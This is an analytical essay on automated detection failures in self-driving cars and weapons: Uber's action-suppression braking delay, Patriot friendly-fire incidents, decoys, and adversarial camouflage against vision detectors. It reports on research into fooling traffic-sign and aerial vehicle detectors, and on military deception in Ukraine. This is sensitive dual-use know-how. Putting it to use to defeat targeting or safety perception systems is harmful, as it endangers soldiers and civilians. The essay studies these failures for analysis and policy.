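False alarms can also make a system less useful later. Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that earlier warnings give drivers more time to respond but are more likely to be unnecessary, and that frequent unnecessary warnings reduce drivers' trust. An engineer who considers only the immediate effects of each false alarm will therefore set the alarm threshold too low.

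In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air-defence system encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable error could lead to a shootdown. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack.

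### One second without braking

Uber called its rule "action suppression". According to the NTSB, the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when this delay began.

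If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. But a situation counted as an emergency only if it already required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. The car would therefore brake hard in an emergency only if the danger eased during the delay.

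Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It also had reason to worry about being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking may be technically reasonable. It objected mainly to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. In effect, Uber was relying on the operator as a second check, but she was looking down when the one-second delay began. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

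### How much braking could have changed

The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, when the software detected the emergency, and it had about 22 metres left. A simple calculation can show what braking from that moment would have achieved. It assumes that braking starts at zero with no mechanical delay, builds up at the permitted rate and stops increasing at 7 m/s². Under Uber's original rate limit, the car's speed after *t* seconds would be 19.2 − 2.5*t*² metres per second, and it would cover the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds. If the full 7 m/s² were available at once, the speed at impact would be

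√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond a slowdown already planned for a turn (the recorded case) | About 39 mph |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³, the original limit | About 35 mph |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³, the limit after the crash | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |

Removing the one-second block alone would have made only a small difference, because under the original rate limit braking force would have had too little time to build up. Raising the rate limit as well would have helped much more. At 23 mph the car would have had about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

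The 7 m/s² braking limit also mattered, because police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Had it braked that hard from the first instant, it would have stopped in just over 20 metres, slightly short of Herzberg. But braking takes time to reach full strength, and if the deceleration had built up at 20 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 16 mph. These figures also don't account for her walking. Slowing the car would have given her a little longer to get out of its path.

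The car already had a Volvo system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scene on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

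Uber resumed testing in December 2018. By then it had gradually removed action suppression, raised the rate limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It had also moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In its NTSB interviews, Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. However, the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, with other changes to the software, so this does not show that Uber could have safely removed action suppression at 45 mph.

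### Phantom braking and stationary objects

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Cars from many manufacturers sometimes brake hard for no obvious reason, which is known as phantom braking. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y by May 2022. The number of complaints doesn't show how often it happens, since many drivers never complain and some may be mistaken about the cause. Cummings also estimated in 2023 that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars with human drivers.

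Braking can be dangerous even when the other vehicle is real. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The car went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles. The robotaxi had detected the other car, so a better detector alone would not have prevented the crash.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by giving less weight to a whole class of detections. Hackaday, a technology site, explains that simple car radars have poor angular resolution, so they cannot easily tell whether a stationary object is in the car's path or beside it. Road signs, parked cars and concrete dividers all reflect radar, and a car that braked for every such reflection would be almost unusable on a motorway.

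Hackaday suggests that Tesla gave the cameras more weight than the radar at high speed. Tesla's manual warned that its cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. Hackaday suggests this weighting also explains why a Tesla drove into a barrier in Mountain View, but its article relied on the NTSB's preliminary report. The NTSB later gave the probable cause as Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond. That finding does not settle why the car failed to brake, so the role of discounted radar signals remains unproven.

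Discounting stationary objects raises the threshold for reacting to all of them. This makes sense for road signs, which are common and harmless, but it also applies to a broken-down lorry in the car's lane. Designers have to weigh the rarity of such obstructions, which favours a high threshold, against the harm of a collision, which favours a low one. They can avoid much of this conflict by finding better evidence about whether the object is in the way.

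### A safeguard that fired

On 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to UPI (2003), White wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns.

By then, commanders had added a safeguard, apparently because they wanted a second look before each engagement. Hawley explains that the Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference.

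The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead.

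News reports of the official investigation differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. If the centre did intend to fire, the standby rule worked as planned, but the second look did not reveal the error.

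The Washington Post also reports that two batteries and the command centre all identified the same supposed missile, which made each of them more confident. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if the reports had been independent. In the tank example, a second independent report would multiply the likelihood ratio by 95 again. When reports share a cause, the second adds much less and may add nothing.

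In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile track. This may explain the batteries' reports near Karbala. If so, the second radar helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. Postol presents the idea as a guess, and the investigation's public summary does not explain the misidentification.

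The Army already knew by 1992 that interference could produce false targets. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an Army official acknowledged that year that electronic noise from American equipment had caused Patriots to fire at phantom targets in the Gulf War.

After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

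### When holding back is the safer mistake

Uber and the American commanders both tried to give a person time to catch a false alarm. Uber had the car hold off braking for one second but did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car failed to brake when it should have. The commanders allowed more time, but readying a launcher both ended the wait and released the missile, so the Patriot fired when it should not have.

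Cars and weapons also differ in which error is more dangerous. A car may kill someone if it fails to brake for a person, but braking for a shadow will often only jolt its passengers. With a weapon, firing at the wrong object may kill, while holding fire usually spares the object. Uber's remedy was to let the car act sooner in an emergency. In a weapon searching for vehicles, the same remedy could lead to attacks on more buses.

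Holding fire can still be the more dangerous choice in air defence, because a real missile heading for a barracks may kill the people inside. A battery can safely hold fire when a missile is heading for empty desert. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said that Patriots had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. The same weapon may therefore need different firing thresholds for the same kind of target, depending on what is at risk.

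Engineers cannot copy a threshold or a safe default from cars to weapons, but some lessons carry over. A delay is useful only if it brings new evidence and a person or another system has time to act on it. A car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres every second. Waiting a minute may do little harm when a drone is watching a parked vehicle, so designers can require much more checking. As in the Tornado case, however, a human check will not help much if the person sees only the machine's own misleading data.

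Designers also have to decide what happens when the delay ends. After its delay, Uber's car could only slow down gradually in the emergencies where it most needed to brake. The Patriot returned to automatic engagement, although the tactical director expected another chance to decide. A weapon could avoid the Patriot's problem by having separate controls for preparing to fire and for firing, and by holding fire until someone uses the second. Holding fire by default would be a poor choice against a mass missile attack.

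None of these lessons seems to depend on machine learning. If Uber had used a hand-written detector that gave the same late warning, action suppression would still have delayed braking. If a learned classifier had produced the false missile track, the order to make the launchers ready would still have caused the system to fire automatically. The rare-target calculation uses a detector's error rates, regardless of how engineers built it.

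One objection to calling the lesson entirely independent of the detector is that learned perception may well have caused many of the false alarms that led Uber to add action suppression. With hand-written criteria, engineers might have found and corrected the faulty rule without delaying every emergency response. The Patriot's history weakens this objection, since its false targets were still a problem more than a decade after the Army had acknowledged them.

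The second objection is stronger. To use the threshold rule, engineers must know how much more often a given score occurs with a real threat than without one. Distribution shift can change that relationship for a learned detector, so a high score may become weaker evidence of a threat. A threshold that worked in testing could then cause many more false alarms in use. Interference had a similar effect on the Patriot, but engineers could at least measure radio signals at the site. With a learned detector, they may not know which change in the scene to look for.

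## Accidental error on roads and deliberate deception in war

In war, an opponent may change the scene on purpose. Road users seldom have reason to fool a car, so self-driving cars' errors come mostly from chance conditions of light, weather and traffic. A weapon with similar software could do as well in tests and still fail nearly every time against someone who has learned how to deceive it. This limits what both road cases and air-defence accidents can prove about weapons.

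### Rare scenes, new places and opponents

A learned detector can encounter a scene it handles badly for three reasons. The scene may be rare, such as an overturned lorry on the roads where the developers tested the car. Distribution shift can make a rare scene common without anyone intending it, as when a car moves to a dustier region. An opponent can also create a scene to cause a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector always gets one particular scene in 1,000 wrong and the rest right. Its error rate in testing is 0.1 per cent, but the rate rises wherever that scene is more common, as with the vehicles in odd positions considered earlier. An opponent who can find the scene and keep repeating it can raise the rate to 100 per cent.

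If *p*(*x*) is how often a scene *x* occurs and *e*(*x*) is the chance of an error in it, then tests measure

average error = Σ *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

Distribution shift changes *p*(*x*), how often each scene occurs, and engineers can estimate the new average error rate by sampling scenes from the new place. When an opponent chooses the scene, its usual frequency no longer matters. The error rate becomes the largest *e*(*x*), the chance of error on a given scene, among the scenes the opponent can produce, and this can be high even if the average over ordinary scenes is low.

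The opponent still has to find a disguise that works. If one in 1,000 does and the opponent tries them at random, the chance of finding one is about 10 per cent after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99 per cent after 5,000. On a battlefield, the opponent may lose a lorry and its driver with every failed try, so nobody would make that many. With a captured drone, or similar software on a computer, an opponent could make thousands of tries safely. The danger to an army therefore depends partly on how well it keeps its software out of enemy hands.

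### Somersaults and a cardboard box

People can also find a detector's weak points using common sense. The best-known example comes from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, engineers trained it on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

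The software detected none of the eight. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a stripped fir tree. Scharre, quoted in Business Insider, explains that the developers had trained the software on people walking and that a human would easily have seen through these tricks.

With only eight attempts, zero detections would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 31 per cent even if the attempts had been independent. They were not all independent, because at least two pairs of Marines moved together. Task & Purpose gives no figure for how often the software detected Marines who walked normally that day, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the tricks. Scharre warned in 2023 that the result did not reflect what AI could do by then. A detector trained on far more varied examples would probably recognise somersaulting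 people.

The box is a harder problem. The person inside is hidden, and a guard would be suspicious only because boxes don't normally move. More pictures of people would not teach a system that. Pictures of moving boxes might, but the Marines could then find another way to hide.

The test involved both distribution shift and deception. The software failed because the movements were unfamiliar to it. The Marines chose those movements knowing what the training data contained, because they had spent six days supplying it.

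### Road signs that fooled one car

Researchers have also deceived cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception in real driving. A larger test suggests such results depend heavily on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable and tried them on four recent car models. They designed the patterns using publicly available software because manufacturers keep their own software secret.

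Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that had introduced the methods. The other two combinations worked in all three trials, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The average therefore overstates the threat to the other three cars, on which no pattern worked, and understates the threat to the vulnerable one, against which an opponent would have needed only one of the two successful patterns. These results come from only three trials per combination, at 5 mph in sunshine.

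One likely reason for the many failures is that three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they passed the spot, retaining it for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a pattern meant to make the car report a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

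Suppose that a pattern works with probability 0.5 at each of ten independent moments. It hides a real sign with probability

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%,

but creates a false one with probability

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Real moments are not independent, so the true gap would be smaller. But Wang and colleagues prove that with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is never easier than creating one.

A longer memory would have helped Uber's car in Tempe, but in a weapon it would also make mistakes persist. If the software keeps the label "tank" once it has assigned it, an opponent needs to deceive it only once, and an odd shadow could cause the same lasting error by accident.

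### Printed patterns seen from the air

Weapons often use a drone's view from above. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested whether printed patterns can hide a vehicle from that angle. Woo and Lee designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy might not have. They put the patterns on or around three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, collecting 7,351 frames.

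In computer tests, patterns on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that a vehicle was there by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better. On a street, it left the detector with 20 to 34 per cent of its usual confidence, compared with 43 to 75 per cent for the ground pattern. In a car park, the roof pattern left 21 to 75 per cent.

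These effects are large, but the detector may still report a car at lower confidence, depending on the decision threshold. The special design accounted for only part of the effect. In the computer tests, the designed roof pattern reduced the detector's average precision, a standard score for accuracy, from 56 to 6 per cent, but a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20 per cent.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) emphasises that, in its simulations, between half and nine-tenths of the decals' apparent success against vehicle detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. The designed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Some programs that mark out a vehicle's exact shape were much more vulnerable, although the most affected one had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles before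 decals were added.

They then printed a pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, the detector never lost the vehicle. The simulation had given a success rate of 12.1 per cent. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7 per cent of the time, since

(1 − 0.121)²¹ ≈ 0.07.

The experiment therefore shows only that the success rate for such models is probably below 13.3 per cent, not that the pattern fails outside the computer.

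Another of their simulations shows how much an opponent gains from choosing the scene. A printable pattern meant to work on every vehicle succeeded in 10 of 24 test pictures. When the researchers designed a separate pattern for each picture, all 24 succeeded. An enemy can't know exactly which picture a drone will take, so the second result is a worst case that no army is likely to face.

Some results are more encouraging for camouflage designers, but they also have limits. *VFACamou* (2026) reports a wearable pattern that considerably reduced detection by eight detectors. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars in its real-world tests, so its results don't show how a full-size vehicle would look to a moving drone in bad weather. Shrestha and colleagues cite one earlier study in which patterns on real cars worked against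 an overhead detector, and another which concluded that the threat may be smaller than researchers had thought. These experiments make it likely that patterns can sometimes defeat a known detector at short range, but they give much less reason to expect one pattern to work against an unknown detector from any height.

### Decoys in Kosovo

Armies used decoys long before machine learning was used to recognise targets. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, gives an A-10 attack pilot's account of them from NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian forces in Kosovo. Anti-aircraft fire kept the pilots above 10,000 feet, where it was hard to tell a decoy from a real tank, even with powerful binoculars. They often didn't try, and struck whatever they found. Haun argues this was reasonable because bombs were plentiful and targets rare.

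NATO later investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the results.

| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit accepted on the evidence of several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Known decoys account for only 5 per cent, but the true share was probably higher. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes and some of the 67 accepted ones may also have hit decoys. NATO could accept a pilot's report if just one other source, such as cockpit video, supported it, and a good decoy looks real on video. If all 60 unconfirmed targets had been decoys, the share would have been 38 per cent.

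Haun's defence of striking everything works only if hitting the wrong target does no harm. On 12 May 1999 he found a long metal building with tank tracks leading to it from freshly dug earthworks, in a village where intelligence had reported Serbian armour. He bombed it, and for over a decade he believed he had destroyed tanks. When he visited in 2010, the family who owned the barn told him the Serbian troops had left the day before the attack. The family had then put a tractor, a car and 60 sheep in the barn. The couple in the attached house escaped into the woods.

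Nobody had staged the barn to deceive him. His clues were all accurate, but they no longer meant that tanks were inside. A trained network that relied on tracks and earthworks could make the same mistake.

### Stripes, mannequins and false drones in Ukraine

Some of the deception in the Ukraine war is aimed at software. In June 2026, Russian trucks appeared in black-and-white stripes, a pattern like the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. According to TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* (2026), Russia had earlier covered military aircraft with tyres to confuse missiles that steer by matching images. The striped paint is a deliberate attempt to cause distribution shift. Todd Humphreys explains in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to be in the training data, so software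 may not recognise them.

It is uncertain whether the stripes work. Humphreys told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but that developers would need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which the Russians could change the pattern. An officer said in United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, that the paint would not stop Ukraine from burning the trucks. The officer has a reason to say so, but is also in a position to know. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) cites the quality of the sensors and algorithms as a factor, along with the use of thermal cameras, which stripes alone may not fool. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often drones miss striped and plain trucks.

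In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported dummy air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian agency UNN says in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) that they were meant to distract drones that use machine vision. Later that month, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reported cheap inflatable tanks, aircraft and air-defence systems, some of them from China. Many decoys target people as much as software. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops left in plain sight, close to well-hidden real ones, for drone operators to find.

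The clearest measurable effect of deception is on cost. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000 and carries a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded partly by building interceptor drones for about $2,500, which reduces the cost of each false alarm but not the number of false alarms. Because the decoys imitate the radar signal itself, they can fool defences that don't use a learned classifier. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

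Decoys also upset the arithmetic of decision thresholds. In the earlier example of a drone surveying 10,000 objects, 10 of them tanks, the strictest threshold found six tanks and gave one false report, so about 86 per cent of its reports were correct. Suppose the enemy adds 30 decoys that the software scores just like tanks. It now reports 18 of those as well, and the share of correct reports falls to

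6 / (6 + 1 + 18) = 24%.

Raising the threshold further would not help much, because it would remove real tanks and decoys in the same proportion. The army would need another kind of evidence, such as heat from an engine.

### Who suffers when deception works

Deception does not always put the same people at risk.

| What the opponent does | Error | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real target, as with the box or perhaps the stripes | Missed detection | The force relying on the detector, and anyone it protects |
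| Sets out decoys | False alarm | Mostly the attacker's supply of weapons, but also people near the decoy |
| Makes a military object look civilian | Wrong label | The attacker at first, then civilians with similar vehicles |
| Makes a civilian object look military | False alarm | Civilians |

Serbian troops in Kosovo took civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking, and drove from village to village to expel the inhabitants. The disguise protected the troops from air attack. If pilots or a weapon's developers had responded by treating ordinary cars as suspect, they would have put civilian drivers in danger.

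Reducing one kind of error can likewise increase another. An army that loses soldiers to striped or hidden vehicles has good reason to lower its detection threshold or accept a vaguer resemblance to a truck, but either change could put more civilian lorries on the target list. Most of the camouflage experiments measure only missed vehicles, so they provide little evidence about this danger. The road-sign research suggests that false targets deserve at least as much testing as missed ones, because when a system keeps its labels in memory, it is easier to create a false object than to hide a real one.

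### Accidents with nobody to blame for deceit

The NTSB did not attribute the fatal crashes in Tempe, Williston, Delray Beach or Mountain View to an attempt to deceive a car. These four crashes do not rule out deception elsewhere, but the best-known road deaths are evidence only about accidental error. Researchers have shown that some cars can be deceived, but their demonstrations do not show how those cars would perform against people who practise deception daily.

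Investigators also did not blame enemy deception for the air-defence accidents that destroyed Flight 655, the Tornado and Nathan White's F/A-18. Anyone who rejects the road cases because nobody was trying to fool the cars has to reject these accidents for the same reason.

Systems that use hand-written criteria can be deceived too, as the radar decoys over Ukraine show. An enemy who learned the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have designed a missile that did not meet them. Engineers can at least look for such gaps by reading the criteria, whereas the developers of a trained network have to search by trial and error, much as the enemy does.

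Road cases still show what can happen after an input has confused the software. Under Uber's rules, the car would have responded as badly to a deliberately disguised object as it did to Elaine Herzberg, and software that does not detect dust would be no better at reporting smoke an enemy released. An accident can reveal a weakness that an opponent would then look for, and opponents can read the crash reports because they are public.

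Measuring how often deception would succeed requires tests in which people try hard to fool the system and can change their methods. The Marines' test was a small example. To learn how easily a current weapon could be deceived, testers would have to repeat it with that weapon's software, and again after each round of retraining.

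## Why road failures are better documented and how that skews the evidence

Anyone can look up how Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg 2.6 seconds before the car hit her, but no comparable log seems to be public for any strike in which learned software helped to find the target. Uber's car recorded its own decisions, and an agency that had not built, bought or approved the car obtained the recordings and published what they showed. When a weapon fails, the force that used it usually holds the data, investigates the failure and decides how much to release.

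### How the road record is made

The Tempe car was a development vehicle, so Uber had equipped it to record far more than an ordinary car does. According to the NTSB, eleven cameras continually filmed the surroundings, and a separate dashboard system filmed the operator. Investigators also had logs from the driving software, data from the standard Volvo systems and the operator's phone records. They identified the version of the driving software and had the city count pedestrians on that stretch of road (66 in a day).

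The NTSB puts its factual reports in a public docket, an online file for each investigation, so outsiders can check other accounts of a crash against them. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report describes a narrower limit: the software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

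The NTSB is also independent of the regulator, NHTSA. Sumwalt (2019), then the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the agency finds causes and makes recommendations but sets no standards and certifies no equipment. It therefore had no earlier approval of its own to defend, and Sumwalt called NHTSA's approach to safety "misguided". But the NTSB investigates only significant road accidents, compared with every civil aviation accident.

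Many other crashes become public through the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and set the current rules.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
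|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Monthly report if the car crashed alone or struck something | No report |

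A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about safety defects, and the agency publishes the resulting recalls. A recall can reveal a problem before it causes a well-known crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. These facts show that the cars handled construction zones badly, but not whether they failed to recognise the zones or recognised them and planned badly.

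Lawsuits are another source, because discovery lets each side demand documents and data from the other. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. A settlement can keep such evidence out of open court, and Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family in 2024 shortly before trial.

Courts have revealed much less about weapons. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis, but in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims in *Koohi v. United States* because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

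### Gaps in the road record

Companies sometimes leave the most important part of a crash out of their reports. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Its staff tried to show officials a video, but connection problems interrupted the video, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

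California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Engineers who reviewed the crash for the company found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which was why the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise's first reports described a collision that another driver had started, but omitted the recognition error that made it worse.

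Other omissions are legal, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that the written accounts help researchers understand how a crash happened, and that companies should rarely be able to hide the details of a crash on a public road.

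A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's database probably does not show the full number of driver-assistance crashes or the factors behind them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Its cars can then look less safe than those of a manufacturer that collects less data.

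Even a full NTSB investigation can lack the data needed to understand a perception failure. In San Antonio, the NTSB obtained data on the driver's gaze, measured five times a second. He looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five seconds before the crash, yet the car's monitoring software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. But the module that should have stored what the car detected ahead recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Investigators knew that the car had not requested emergency braking, but not what each sensor had detected, how confident the system was, or whether it had judged the vehicle ahead to be stationary. No federal rule required Ford to record any of this.

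The database also lacks mileage, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from it. For example, a company with 20 crashes in a million miles has more crashes than one with 10 in 200,000 miles, but its rate is lower, at 20 crashes per million miles compared with 50.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency decided in May 2026 to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged. Several commenters wanted the order to require more information. NHTSA said that collecting fleet mileage would change the order's purpose, which is to give early warning of defects, and that requiring reports of near misses would add to companies' work. The agency can still request mileage in an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

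Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the order with a national database and require manufacturers to report quarterly, for at least five years, how many miles automated driving systems have driven. In testimony to a House committee, Brooks (2026) objected that a draft of the bill would require less extensive crash reports than NHTSA already collects and would let manufacturers hide the details. Researchers might then be able to calculate crash rates but know less about each crash.

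### What armed forces release

The force whose weapon failed normally appoints the investigators. American forces often run a confidential safety inquiry alongside an investigation that they may later publish. Confidentiality encourages witnesses to admit mistakes, which probably makes the safety inquiry more accurate, but outsiders don't see the frankest analysis. The public report may also come out late and incomplete, as the partly blacked-out report on USS Gettysburg did.

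Classification makes failures even harder to document when software helps choose targets. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses machine-learning software to detect people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the project has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's software assisted is also classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, which records civilian casualties.

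Much of the public history of Maven comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews. Kraus praises the book's neutrality but suggests that readers may wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. For instance, a member of the Maven team has claimed that if the military had deployed the software sooner, it would have saved ten civilians who died in an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Maven played no part in that strike, and outsiders have no logs to check the claim against.

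The clearest contrast with Tempe is a 2019 case in which American forces attacked a vehicle near Barisha, Syria, after Maven had detected it.

| What an outsider might ask | Tempe | Barisha |
|---|---|---|
| When did the role of the software become public? | Soon after the crash | In 2026, in Manson's book |
| What did the software detect, and when? | A list of labels and predicted paths, timed to a tenth of a second | A vehicle that people had missed, with no public log |
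| How confident was it? | Not published | Not published |
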